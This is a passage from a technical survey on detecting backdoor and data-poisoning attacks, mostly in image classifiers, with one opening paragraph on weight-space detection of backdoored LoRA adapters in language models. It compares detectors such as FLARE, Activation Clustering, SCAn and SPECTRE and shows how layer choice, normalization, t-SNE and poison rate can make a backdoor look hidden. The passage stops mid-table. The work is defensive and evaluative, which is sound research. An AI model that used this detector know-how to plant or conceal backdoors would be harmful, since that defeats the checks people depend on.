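In language models, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) examined adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model. Adapters at later layers gave higher probe AUROCs than those at early layers, while the adapter's rank, which determines its size, made little difference. Other measures also peaked at late layers, but at slightly different settings. Because the modification moved along with the layer being measured, the result doesn't show how one fixed backdoor looks at different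 depths.

### Pooling all the layers

Some attacks have no single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the attacker gives each poisoned image the label of the next class, so the network has to recognise both the trigger and the source class. In an untargeted attack, the labels are random. *FLARE* plotted representations from CIFAR-10 networks with both kinds of backdoor. With a BadNets trigger, poisoned samples separated from clean ones at shallow and middle layers in both attacks, but the separation faded at deep layers in the all-to-all attack. With an all-to-all WaNet backdoor, poisoned and clean samples looked mixed at most layers.

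The *FLARE* detector therefore combines activations from the whole network:

1. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the output of every channel in every hidden layer.
2. They use the mean μ and variance σ² stored in the network's batch normalization layers to replace each activation a with its Gaussian density, exp(−(a − μ)²/(2σ²))/√(2πσ²). (The paper prints the exponent without the square, apparently by mistake.) Unusually large and unusually small activations both get low values.
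3. They keep the lowest value in each channel and join these numbers across all layers into one long vector per sample.
4. They compress the vectors with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and cluster the whole dataset by density.
5. If the larger cluster breaks up too easily, they drop the last remaining layer and repeat the clustering.
6. They flag whichever of the two main clusters holds together over the wider range of density levels.

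The fifth step is necessary because the detector clusters all classes at once. The last layers separate the classes, so clean samples would form many clusters if those layers were kept. In one test, dropping the last layers reduced the false positive rate from 20.15% to 0%.

The table compares the detector with Activation Clustering on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate. Each range covers all the attacks of that kind.

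| Kind of attack | Attacks | Activation Clustering: poison caught | *FLARE*: poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single target class | 8 | 0–99.9% | 98.1–100% |
| All-to-all | 7 | 0–0.04% | 95.8–100% |
| Untargeted | 7 | 0–0.7% | 80.5–100% |

*FLARE* flagged at most 0.27% of clean samples in these tests. It caught 92.1% of the poisoned samples in the Adap-Patch attack. The lowest detection rate in the table, 80.5%, is for untargeted WaNet.

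Using more layers is only part of the reason for the improvement over Activation Clustering. The two methods also differ in their features and clustering algorithms, and the poisoned fraction of each class changes between the rows. At a 10% poison rate, a single-target attack poisons about half the target class, but an all-to-all attack poisons only about a tenth of each class, which makes the poison harder for k-means to isolate. A reduced version that kept only the single most unusual activation from each layer still caught between 88% and 100% of the poison in five attacks, which is better evidence for pooling across layers.

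### Choosing a layer with oracle labels

An evaluator who measures every layer and reports the best one uses oracle labels both to calculate the scores and to choose among them, so chance alone raises the result. If the activations of 30 poisoned and 1,000 clean test images follow the same distribution, the AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.05. The best of ten independent layers would average about 0.58. Results from real layers are correlated, so the inflation is smaller, but choosing among several measures or training runs adds to it.

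A defender also can't choose the layer the way an evaluator can. For WaNet, an evaluator could report 98.1% detection at layer 8 of Jebreel and colleagues' network, while a defender following their rule for choosing a layer would get 91.0%. Ahlers and colleagues restored accuracy to 89.7% for WaNet at the best depth. In a simulated deployment, their method applied the repair at the first depth where it changed the prediction, and accuracy was 71.4% by the tenth triggered image. Some of this drop comes from the choice of depth, and some from having to estimate the shift without matching clean images.

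Fixing the layer in advance avoids this bias but can make an attack look better hidden than it is. At the penultimate layer, Jebreel and colleagues' detector caught 59.8% of WaNet images and 99.1% of IAD images. One layer earlier, it caught 98.1% and 99.7%, so the difference between the attacks nearly disappeared.

An evaluator can choose the layer using some attacks and training runs and report the score on others, or report the score at every layer. Raw silhouettes are a poor basis for comparing layers, though, because coordinates unrelated to the trigger lower the silhouette, and layers differ in how many coordinates they have. In the ResNet18 usually used for CIFAR-10, an early layer outputs 65,536 numbers per image and the penultimate layer only 512.

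Automatic rules also have settings to choose. *FLARE* stops dropping layers when the stability of the larger cluster passes a threshold, set to 0.02 by default. Raising the threshold to 0.04 increased false positives for a clean-label attack from 0% to 33.9%, and at 0.05 false positives for an all-to-all attack reached 40.7%. Thresholds from 0.01 to 0.03 worked for all five attacks tested, but a defender facing a new attack or dataset would have no poisoned samples to check whether they still work.

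### Differences between architectures

Tajalli and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 measurements on VGG16, another convolutional network, and on a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They ranked eight attacks by the silhouette and DSWD combined. The ResNet18 ranking agreed well with the VGG16 ranking (Kendall's τ = 0.73) but much less with the transformer ranking (τ = 0.35). For eight attacks, τ between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so 0.35 is not clearly different from no agreement.

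Several backdoors barely worked on the transformer. The table shows four of the attacks. BppAttack's trigger slightly reduces the number of colours in an image.

| Attack | Success rate: ResNet18 / VGG16 / transformer | Silhouette | DSWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.26 | 2.01 / 2.78 / 2.72 |
| Narcissus | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0.49 / 0.46 / 0.47 | 2.23 / 3.36 / 3.43 |
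| WaNet | 98.5% / 99.4% / 22.1% | 0.38 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 1.83 / 1.98 / 0.29 |
| BppAttack | 99.8% / 59.5% / 3.5% | 0.50 / 0.33 / 0.17 | 1.91 / 1.17 / 0.02 |

Failed attacks explain most of the disagreement for DSWD but not for the silhouette. Between ResNet18 and the transformer, the published values give a τ of 0.43 for DSWD and 0.07 for the silhouette. Without WaNet and BppAttack, these rise to 0.87 and 0.33. BadNets is the clearest case of a change that attack failure does not explain, because it always succeeds on both networks. Its silhouette is the highest of the eight attacks on ResNet18 but only the fifth highest on the transformer, while its DSWD is larger on the transformer.

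The transformer was also less accurate than ResNet18, classifying 80.6% of clean images correctly when trained without a backdoor, compared with 94.7%. Less accurate networks may form less tightly clustered classes, which would affect the silhouette regardless of architecture. Because Tajalli and colleagues measured all three networks at the penultimate layer, they can't tell whether the transformer separates the samples less or separates them at a different layer.

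Other studies change the architecture and the dataset together, so either could explain a difference in results. In Jebreel and colleagues' tests, Activation Clustering caught 99.5% of BadNets images on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, but 0.3% on traffic signs with MobileNetV2. *FLARE* kept the dataset fixed and caught at least 99.9% of poisoned samples in five attacks with both VGG19 and MobileNetV2, although the false positive rate rose to 9.9% for one untargeted attack on VGG19.

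### Measuring influence instead of activations

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, replaced activations with each sample's influence on the network's parameters. In general, an influence function estimates how the trained parameters would change if one training sample counted slightly more. It starts from the gradient of that sample's loss, which for the weights of a final linear classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss is

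(p − y)rᵀ,

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, y has a 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere, and r is the penultimate representation. The gradient therefore combines the representation with how well the network fits the label. Two samples with similar representations can still have different influences, particularly when the calculation includes earlier layers.

Liu and colleagues found that moving to influence space raised the silhouette score by an average of 122% across eight attacks, enough to take a score from 0.20 to 0.44. If they averaged the percentage changes of individual attacks, though, one attack with an initial score near zero could account for much of the increase. The effect on defences is easier to interpret. Across three datasets, the average attack success rate after defence was 47.2% with ordinary representations and 3.8% in influence space.

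## How normalization and dimension reduction change the result

Researchers usually subtract a mean from the activations or rescale them before calculating a separation score, and they often reduce hundreds of coordinates to ten or two. A step that leaves one measure unchanged can greatly alter another, so two studies that process the activations differently can report very different silhouette scores for the same network, layer and samples.

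The table shows how each step affects measures within the target class. D is the Mahalanobis distance between the two group means, with the covariance recalculated without shrinkage after each step. The hyperplane column shows whether a flat boundary can separate the groups.

| Step | Silhouette, k-means | Spectral outlier score | D | Separating hyperplane | Angles between vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
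| Subtract one vector from every sample | Same | Same | Same | Same | Change |
| Rotate all samples together | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply every sample by c | Same | Multiplied by c², same ranking | Same | Same | Same |
| Scale each coordinate separately | Changes | Changes | Same | Same | Change |
| Whiten | Changes | Changes | Same | Same | Change |
| Scale each vector to unit length | Changes | Changes | Changes | Can appear or vanish | Same |
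| Keep the class's top principal components | Can rise or fall | Same | Same or smaller | Can vanish, not appear | Change |
| Keep a few independent components | Can rise or fall | Changes | Same or smaller | Can vanish, not appear | Change |
| Map with t-SNE | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

With shrinkage, some of the entries for D no longer hold, because mixing the covariance with a multiple of the identity makes D depend on the scale of each coordinate. Scaling the coordinates can also change which separating hyperplane a support vector machine or a regularised probe finds, though it doesn't affect whether one exists.

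### Centring

Subtracting the class mean or the mean of the whole dataset moves all samples in a class by the same amount, so the distances between them don't change. The spectral score, however, requires subtracting the class mean. In Tran and colleagues' bird class, the mean vector had a length of 78.8. Without centring, it would contribute about 6,200 along its own direction, compared with a variance of 285 in the direction in which the clean images vary most. The top singular vector would then point almost exactly along the mean and reveal little about the poison.

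Centring also changes angles, because they depend on the origin. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are about 11 degrees apart, but subtracting their mean makes them point in opposite directions.

### Scaling coordinates and whitening

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation stops coordinates with large values from dominating distances, but it ignores correlations. In the earlier example of two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, this scaling changes nothing, so the cloud stays long and narrow, whereas whitening would make it round.

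Whitening can reverse how two attacks rank by silhouette. In the earlier comparison, attack A shifted samples by 5 along a direction with variance 1, and attack B shifted them by 10 along a direction with variance 25. The silhouettes were 0.012 for A and 0.044 for B. Whitening with the clean covariance leaves A's shift at 5 and its silhouette at 0.012, but reduces B's shift to 2 and its silhouette to 0.002. The best linear AUROC for each attack stays the same.

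These figures assume that the scale comes from clean samples, not from the pooled class. If the shift of 5 in the 512-dimensional example, with 5,000 clean samples and 150 poisoned ones, lies in a single coordinate, poisoning raises the pooled variance of that coordinate to 1.71. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation then reduces the shift to 3.8 and the silhouette from 0.012 to 0.007. SPECTRE uses a robust covariance estimate to avoid this problem.

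### Scaling each vector to unit length

Dividing each representation by its length keeps only its direction. Unlike the previous steps, this one is nonlinear, so it can create or destroy a separating boundary. For example, if the clean samples lie at (1, 0), (5, 0) and (10, 0) and the poisoned ones at (5, 1) and (5, −1), no straight line separates them, because one clean sample lies midway between the poisoned ones. Normalization moves all the clean samples to (1, 0) and the poisoned ones to (0.98, ±0.20), where a vertical line separates them. If the two groups differed only in length, the same step would make them identical.

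*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) measured how scaling feature vectors to unit length affects Mahalanobis distances. It tested 44 ImageNet networks on images unlike the training data, not on backdoors. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the networks wrongly accepted an average of 42.5% of the unfamiliar ones without scaling and 34.9% with it.

Without this scaling, images with short representation vectors received small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were familiar. Vector lengths also varied far more within and between classes than a Gaussian model with one shared covariance predicts. The effect of scaling therefore depended on the network. The error rate fell from 41.6% to 26.7% for one transformer but rose from 25.7% to 28.3% for another, whose vector lengths already roughly matched the Gaussian model.

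Poisoned samples with unusually short vectors might escape a Mahalanobis detector, but Müller and Hein did not test this. Studies that scale vectors to unit length measure a different distance from studies that don't, even if both report it as Mahalanobis distance.

### Projection and the silhouette

Projecting the samples of the 512-dimensional example on the direction of the shift removes the 511 irrelevant directions that keep the silhouette close to zero. For a clean sample at position x on this line, let g(u) be the mean distance from a point to a Gaussian group with variance 1 whose mean is u away:

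g(u) = u(2Φ(u) − 1) + 2φ(u),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The mean distance to the sample's own group is a = g(x), and the mean distance to the poisoned group is b = g(x − 5). Averaging (b − a)/max(a, b) over the clean group gives 0.76, and by symmetry the poisoned group has the same average.

The next table shows intermediate cases in which the projection keeps the shift direction and some of the other directions. For comparison, the last column gives the silhouette when k-means splits a clean Gaussian class in half.

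| Dimensions kept | Poisoned and clean samples, oracle labels | Clean class cut in half |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The best linear AUROC is 0.9998 in every row of the oracle-label column, so the silhouette's rise from 0.012 to 0.76 doesn't mean the groups are easier to separate. A clean class in one dimension could have a silhouette of 0.5, while an almost perfectly separable backdoor in 50 dimensions could have a silhouette of 0.11. Silhouettes from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same kind of projection and the same number of dimensions.

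A projection can also discard the shift. When the example has one wide direction, the first principal component follows that direction, and keeping only this component reduces the silhouette to about zero. The silhouette of this class can therefore range from about 0 to 0.76, depending on the projection.

Using oracle labels to choose the projection is also a problem, because even randomly labelled groups then appear to separate. If an evaluator labels 150 random clean samples as poisoned and projects the class's 512-dimensional features onto the difference between the two group means, the silhouette is about 0.36 on the same samples but would be about zero on new ones.

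### Principal and independent components

Chen and colleagues reduced the activations to ten independent components before clustering because Euclidean distance distinguishes near from far points poorly in high dimensions. The usual algorithm for independent components finds the principal components, scales them to equal variance, and rotates them. Rotation does not change the k-means clusters or the silhouette, so any advantage over the same number of principal components must come from equalising the variances, not from making the components independent.

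The silhouette threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 applies only to this procedure, which keeps ten components. A defender who kept two would flag every clean class, because splitting a clean Gaussian class in half would then give a silhouette of roughly a third, which is above the threshold.

Reducing activations to their principal components doesn't change the spectral outlier score, provided the components are computed from the same class that is being scored, because the top singular direction is the first component. The score does change if the activations are reduced to independent components, since these all have equal variance and there is no top direction.

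### Why distances on a t-SNE map are unreliable

t-SNE places samples on a plane by matching neighbourhoods instead of distances. For each sample i, it converts the distances to all other samples into probabilities

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_j − x_i‖²/(2σ_i²)) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_k − x_i‖²/(2σ_i²)),

where the sum runs over all samples except i. It chooses σ_i separately for each sample so that the effective number of neighbours equals a setting called the perplexity, often 30. It then averages the probabilities in both directions and moves points around the plane until similarities based on 1/(1 + distance²) match them as closely as possible.

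Several properties of this procedure make the resulting distances poor measurements:

- The width σ_i adapts to the local density, so a tight group and a loose one can look equally large.
- Samples in distant groups have almost no probability of being neighbours, so the size of the gap between the groups hardly affects the fit.
- Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−C/(2σ_i²)), which cancels, so the map stays the same.

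In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that you can't tell from a t-SNE map how strongly the original data cluster. For any dataset, they can construct another whose silhouette is any chosen fraction of the original's, and t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps from both. A map with a perfect silhouette of 1 can therefore come from data with a silhouette arbitrarily close to 0. Reducing the data to principal components first breaks the exact equivalence, but in their tests, datasets with very different silhouettes still produced similar maps.

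Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can be useful, because irrelevant directions add roughly the same amount to each one. But the amount varies. In the 512-dimensional example, squared distances within a group average 1,024 with a standard deviation of 64, and the shift adds only 25 to squared distances between poisoned and clean samples. Most of a poisoned sample's nearest neighbours are clean, so t-SNE would probably mix the groups even though a flat boundary separates them almost perfectly.

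Small groups are a particular problem for t-SNE, which gives every sample neighbours and so draws isolated samples towards the rest. Bergam and colleagues proved that however extreme an outlier is in the data, its distance from the other points on the map is limited relative to their spread. In a plot of 5,050 financial transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the others, while principal components kept most of them apart. t-SNE similarly pulls a poisoned group towards other samples when the group is smaller than the perplexity. If 150 poisoned images come evenly from nine source classes, each class contributes about 17, so with a perplexity of 30 the neighbourhoods of those 17 have to include other samples.

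*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proved that t-SNE can recover well-separated clusters. However, *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) found real datasets with strong clusters that t-SNE left hidden. Better optimisation didn't solve the problem, because a closer fit to the neighbourhoods sometimes showed the clusters less clearly. A t-SNE plot is therefore reasonable for exploring the data, but a silhouette score calculated from it measures separation in the plot more than separation inside the network.

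### How much the map changes CDBI

Tajalli and colleagues calculated both the silhouette and CDBI, their measure for poisoned groups that split by source class, on t-SNE maps with a perplexity of 30. To test how much CDBI depends on this choice, they recalculated it for 54 configurations, 18 on each of three datasets, using 18 representations of the same activations: the raw 512 coordinates, 50 and 2 principal components, and 15 t-SNE maps (three perplexities with five random seeds each).

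| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between t-SNE seeds (lowest average) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Rank correlation between t-SNE and raw coordinates | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Typical variation of CDBI across t-SNE runs | 12% | 14% | 12% |

The t-SNE ranking of the attacks is consistent across seeds, but that doesn't show it is correct. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it agreed only moderately with the ranking on the raw coordinates. The correlation of 0.52 is imprecise because it comes from only 18 configurations, and a 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.8.

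Tajalli and colleagues also report correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between all 18 representations and their published ranking. However, 15 of the 18 are t-SNE maps, like the one used for the published ranking, so the correlations are limited evidence that the ranking would hold without t-SNE.

The warning against comparing CDBI values between maps should also apply to silhouette values, although the test did not cover them. The paper's main results come from a map made before the t-SNE seed was fixed, so their values are not directly comparable even with those from its retraining experiments.

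Raw coordinates preserve distances but include every irrelevant direction, so they are not necessarily a better standard. The disagreement between the rankings therefore doesn't show which one is closer to what a good detector could achieve.

### Angles between activation gradients

Some measures, such as the cosine similarity that Jebreel and colleagues used, ignore length and compare only directions. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, compare the directions of gradients instead of activations. The gradient for a sample measures how much the score for its label would change if each channel's activation rose slightly. They argue that a backdoored network brings poisoned and clean samples to similar positions by different routes, and that the gradients reflect the difference.

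Their detector works as follows:

1. The defender chooses a layer and calculates each sample's gradient there, averaged over image positions.
2. In each class, they take a trusted clean sample x₀ as a reference and find the sample x* whose gradient has the largest angle to that of x₀.
3. They calculate the class's dispersion, the root mean square of cos θ₀ − cos θ*, where θ₀ and θ* are a sample's angles to x₀ and x*.
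4. They flag classes with unusually high dispersion, using the same median-based rule as SCAn.
5. In a flagged class, they give each sample the closeness score

s = (1 − cos θ*) / [(1 − cos θ*) + (1 − cos θ₀)],

remove samples that score below 0.05, and repeat.

Suppose x₀ is at 0 degrees and x* is at 90. A clean sample at 10 degrees scores 0.98, and a poisoned one at 80 degrees scores 0.02.

If the clean and poisoned gradients form two tight groups at an angle φ, the dispersion is 1 − cos φ however many samples are poisoned. This makes the measure useful when few samples are poisoned, but a single stray sample at the same angle gives the same result, so Yuan and colleagues also tested an average over the 200 farthest samples. Against a weakened clean-label attack with an 88% success rate, using only the farthest sample detected none of the poisoned samples, while averaging over 200 detected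 99.96% of them and wrongly flagged 0.86% of clean samples. Neither version detected any poisoned samples when the attack was weakened to a 12% success rate.

The choice of layer matters even more for this measure than for the others. At the penultimate layer, the score for a label is a linear function of the representation, so the gradient is that label's weight vector. This vector is the same for every sample in the class, so all angles are zero. The detector therefore has to use an earlier layer, and dispersion stood out most in the later middle layers.

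Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the gradient-angle detector caught an average of 96.7% of poisoned samples, compared with 72.8% for SCAn, 10.7% for Spectral Signatures and 6.6% for Activation Clustering. SCAn is the more informative comparison because most attacks poisoned about half the target class, and Activation Clustering's size rule and the squared spectral score don't work at that level. On CTRL, a clean-label attack, the gradient-angle detector caught 99.8% of the poisoned samples and SCAn caught none, but on Adap-Blend SCAn caught 99.2% and the gradient-angle detector caught 89.3%. Angles seem to add information for some attacks, but they don't replace distances.

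### Label smoothing

Training choices can also rescale representations before any processing. Label smoothing, for example, moves some of each label's weight to the other classes. With K classes and a smoothing rate α, the given label gets a weight of 1 − α + α/K and every other label gets α/K, or 0.91 and 0.01 for α = 0.1 and ten classes. The loss is then lowest when the logit for the given label exceeds every other logit by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Raw spectral scores from networks trained with and without smoothing are therefore unlikely to be on the same scale.

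Peng, Yang and colleagues, in *LS2*, showed that smoothing adds the following term to the loss for a sample with label y and representation r:

(α/K) Σ_k (w_y − w_k) · r,

where w_k is the final layer's weight vector for class k. The term pushes all samples with the same label in the same direction, which tightens classes and separates them from one another. But poisoned and clean samples in the target class get the same push, so Peng and colleagues expect little change in the distance between them.

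To separate the two groups, the method gives each sample its own smoothing rate. Samples that the network learns quickly in the first ten epochs get higher rates, up to 0.2. Poisoned samples often learn at a different speed from clean ones, so smoothing affects the two groups by different amounts. The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that four detectors removed for the Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks, each with 150 poisoned images.

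| Detector | No smoothing: Blend / Patch | Standard smoothing: Blend / Patch | Per-sample smoothing: Blend / Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 0% / 0.7% | 3.3% / 1.3% | 0% / 7.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 0.7% / 5.3% | 33.3% / 40.0% | 72.7% / 63.3% |
| SCAn | 11.3% / 6.0% | 13.3% / 32.0% | 72.7% / 54.7% |
| SPECTRE | 2.6% / 4.0% | 66.7% / 78.0% | 82.0% / 80.0% |

Standard smoothing helped SPECTRE far more than expected, given that the distance between the clean and poisoned groups did not change. This is probably because the clean samples became more tightly clustered, so the same distance covered more standard deviations. Activation Clustering hardly improved, as expected with so few poisoned images.

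Label smoothing, a common training setting, raised SPECTRE's removal rate for Adap-Patch from 4% to 78% with the same number of poisoned images. A low separation score therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the attack, and another study that smooths labels may get a very different score for the same attack.

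## How poison rate and attack success change the result

The number of poisoned images affects a separation score in two ways. It changes what the network learns, because the network trains on more or fewer examples of the trigger. It also changes many scores directly, even if the representations stay the same, because those scores depend on the class poison fraction ε. Comparing two networks trained at different poison rates mixes these effects. To measure the direct effect alone, an evaluator can keep one trained network and leave out some of its poisoned images when calculating the score. To measure the effect of learning, they can train networks at several rates and score the same number of poisoned images from each.

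### Changing only the counts

Suppose again that both groups are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 512 directions, and that poisoning shifts the mean by 5. The table keeps the representations fixed, changes only the number of samples in each group, and leaves out sampling noise.

| Measure | Dependence on ε | 150 poisoned, 5,000 clean (ε = 2.9%) | 2,500 and 5,000 (33%) | 5,000 and 5,000 (50%) | 2,500 and 500 (83%) |
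|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear direction (AUROC) | None | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Silhouette with oracle labels | None if the groups are equally spread | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| D with the clean covariance | None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| D with the pooled covariance | D/√(1 + ε(1 − ε)D²) | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| SCAn's J for the true groups | Nε(1 − ε)D² | 3,600 | 41,700 | 62,500 | 10,400 |
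| K-means isolates the poison | Needs a large ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller cluster if the split is correct | min(ε, 1 − ε) | 2.9%, poisoned | 33%, poisoned | Neither | 17%, clean |
| Spectral outlier score (AUROC) | About Φ((1 − 2ε)D/√2) | 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The last row follows from squaring the projections. Let P and C be the projections of a random poisoned and a random clean sample, measured from the pooled mean. The poisoned sample scores higher when P² − C² = (P − C)(P + C) is positive. With a shift this large, P − C is almost always positive, so the result depends on P + C, which has mean (1 − 2ε)D and variance 2. More poison makes the top direction easier to find but worsens the ranking along it, and above 50% poison, clean samples get the higher scores.

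The oracle silhouette depends on ε when one group is tighter than the other. In the earlier example with a tight poisoned group, clean samples scored −0.11 and poisoned ones 0.65. The average over all samples is −0.08 at ε = 2.9%, 0.27 at 50% and 0.52 at 83%, although the samples' positions stay the same.

Averaging the scores within each group and then taking the mean of the two averages removes this effect and gives 0.27 at every ε. *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation* (2024) recommends this per-group average when small clusters matter. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) agrees that the usual average over all points can hide poor separation of a small cluster, but adds that the per-group average can give small clusters too much weight. *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* (2025) warns that the per-group average can favour solutions with a few small outlier clusters.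 That is a problem for a defender who uses the score to choose a clustering, but not when oracle labels already fix the groups.

### Equal poison rates, unequal classes

At a 5% poison rate, the target class contains 2,500 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones on CIFAR-10, but only 500 clean ones on CIFAR-100. Activation Clustering removes a cluster if it holds less than 35% of the class. If k-means separates the two groups perfectly, this rule removes all the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 but all the clean images on CIFAR-100. A network retrained on the remaining CIFAR-100 data would learn the target class entirely from images with the trigger.

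Other methods also assume that clean samples are the majority. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which studies a poisoning attack without a trigger, tested a defence that removes a training sample if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Poisoned samples usually passed this test when they outnumbered the clean samples of the class they were placed among.

*Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) leaves Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE out of its single-target tests at a 5% poison rate on a dataset with many classes, because the poisoned and clean target samples violated the methods' assumptions. It still tests both on an all-to-all attack, which poisons only a small share of each class. Activation Clustering detected 88% to 98% of the poisoned samples in four of the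 seven single-target attacks and none in the other three. It can therefore work even when most of the target class is poisoned, although the version tested may use a different rule from the plain size limit.

One solution is to judge a cluster by its effect on the network instead of its size. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, tested values of ε up to 55%. Their detector works as follows:

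1. The defender splits each class into clusters with an algorithm that looks for dense regions, so the number of clusters is not fixed and their sizes can be very unequal.
2. They subtract the mean of a few trusted clean samples of the class from the mean of each cluster.
3. They add this difference to the representations of clean samples from other classes.
4. They flag the cluster if the network then assigns most of those samples to the cluster's class.

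The difference in the second step estimates the mean shift Δ for a poisoned cluster and is close to zero for a clean cluster, even if clean samples are the minority. The method therefore doesn't require ε to be below one half, but it does require trusted samples.

Networks can also learn a backdoor to different degrees at the same poison rate. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* poisoned 0.1% of the data for the same type of network on several datasets, and the attack succeeded 1.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 60.6% on CIFAR-100. The 50 poisoned images make up 1% of the target class on CIFAR-10 but 9% on CIFAR-100, which might explain the difference. However, the study also fitted the trigger to each dataset, and the order reversed for a VGG19 network trained with images that had passed through an autoencoder. At a 1% poison rate, the attack on that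 network succeeded 89.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 8.9% on CIFAR-100.

Stating the amount of poison relative to the size of a class avoids part of this problem. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) does this, with amounts of 5%, 10% and 20%. When the poison comes from all nine other CIFAR-10 classes, each class contributes a ninth of the amount, so the target class receives as many poisoned images as in an attack with one source class.

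False positive rates also depend on which samples are in the denominator. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) reports a false positive rate of 3.6% for Activation Clustering on CIFAR-10. All the false positives came from the target class, where the method discarded 1,800 of 5,000 clean images, or 36%. In the earlier worked example, k-means grouped a similar share of clean samples with the poison.

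### Opposite movements between 5% and 0.3%

The table shows how silhouette and DSWD, the distance along the classifier's weight vectors, change with the poison rate in Tajalli and colleagues' results for three attacks. Each arrow runs from the value at a 5% poison rate to the value at 0.3%. All three attacks succeeded at least 73% of the time at both poison rates. DFST's trigger is a change in image style.

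| Dataset | ε | BadNets: silhouette | BadNets: DSWD | Blend: silhouette | Blend: DSWD | DFST: silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33% → 2.9% | 0.507 → 0.355 | 2.01 → 2.54 | 0.473 → 0.276 | 2.05 → 2.08 | 0.519 → 0.339 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% → 23% | 0.511 → 0.462 | 1.27 → 1.29 | 0.435 → 0.379 | 1.27 → 1.32 | 0.509 → 0.730 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 91% → 38% | 0.295 → 0.463 | 1.07 → 1.15 | 0.339 → 0.423 | 1.34 → 1.24 | 0.485 → 0.630 |
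| Imagenette | 33% → 2.9% | 0.588 → 0.260 | 1.78 → 1.49 | 0.022 → 0.097 | 1.60 → 1.27 | 0.640 → 0.261 |

Reducing the poison rate lowered all three silhouette scores on CIFAR-10 and raised all three on Tiny ImageNet. The change in the numbers of clean and poisoned samples alone could produce both effects. If Tajalli and colleagues averaged over all points in the usual way, a clean average of 0.34 and a poisoned average of 0.84 would give BadNets on CIFAR-10 a score of 0.507 at the higher rate and 0.355 at the lower one. For DFST on CIFAR-100, a fixed clean average of 0.81 and a fixed poisoned average of 0.45 would reproduce the rise from 0.509 to 0.730. The poisoned average might be lower there because the poisoned samples come from 99 source classes and may form many clumps.

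This explanation is untested, and it could fit many pairs of silhouettes, because a suitable pair of averages exists for each of them. Separate averages for clean and poisoned samples would test it. The t-SNE map could also contribute, because a group of 2,500 images tends to cover a larger area than a group of 150 and so may look more spread out.

CDBI, which compares each source class separately, can't reliably show whether separation on CIFAR-100 is greater at the lower poison rate. For DFST, it fell from 0.475 to 0.260 at the lower rate, which also indicates more separation. But with 150 images from 99 source classes, each class has only one or two images, and a group with one image has a spread of zero, which automatically lowers CDBI.

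The rise in DSWD for BadNets on CIFAR-10 needs another explanation, because DSWD uses test images and doesn't depend on ε. The rise is 26%, which is also much larger than the typical variation between training seeds. The final layer may give the trigger a large weight when a third of the target class contains it, so a small change in the activations would be enough to change the label. When only 150 examples contain the trigger, the weights may mostly reflect ordinary features of the class, so the trigger would have to change the activations more.

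Another measurement by Tajalli and colleagues fits this conjecture. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the trigger-activated change, which is how much adding the trigger changes a channel's activations, rose from 3.90 at the higher poison rate to 8.03 at the lower one. But both measures depend on the scale of the activations, so a difference in scale between the two networks could also explain the result.

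On Imagenette, DSWD fell for BadNets and Blend, but their attack success rates also fell, to 86.7% and 73.5%. DFST still succeeded 99.7% of the time, and its DSWD hardly changed, from 2.20 to 2.15. This suggests that DSWD fell for BadNets and Blend partly because their triggers no longer worked on every test image.

### Failed backdoors

A low separation score is not evidence that an attack is well hidden if the network never learned the backdoor. Small changes in the poison rate can determine whether the network learns it. In the frequency-domain attack on CIFAR-10, raising the poison rate from 0.1% to 0.2% increased the attack success rate from 1.5% to 72.3%.

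The measures respond differently to failure, as these results from Tajalli and colleagues show.

| Attack | Dataset and poison rate | Success rate | Silhouette | DSWD |
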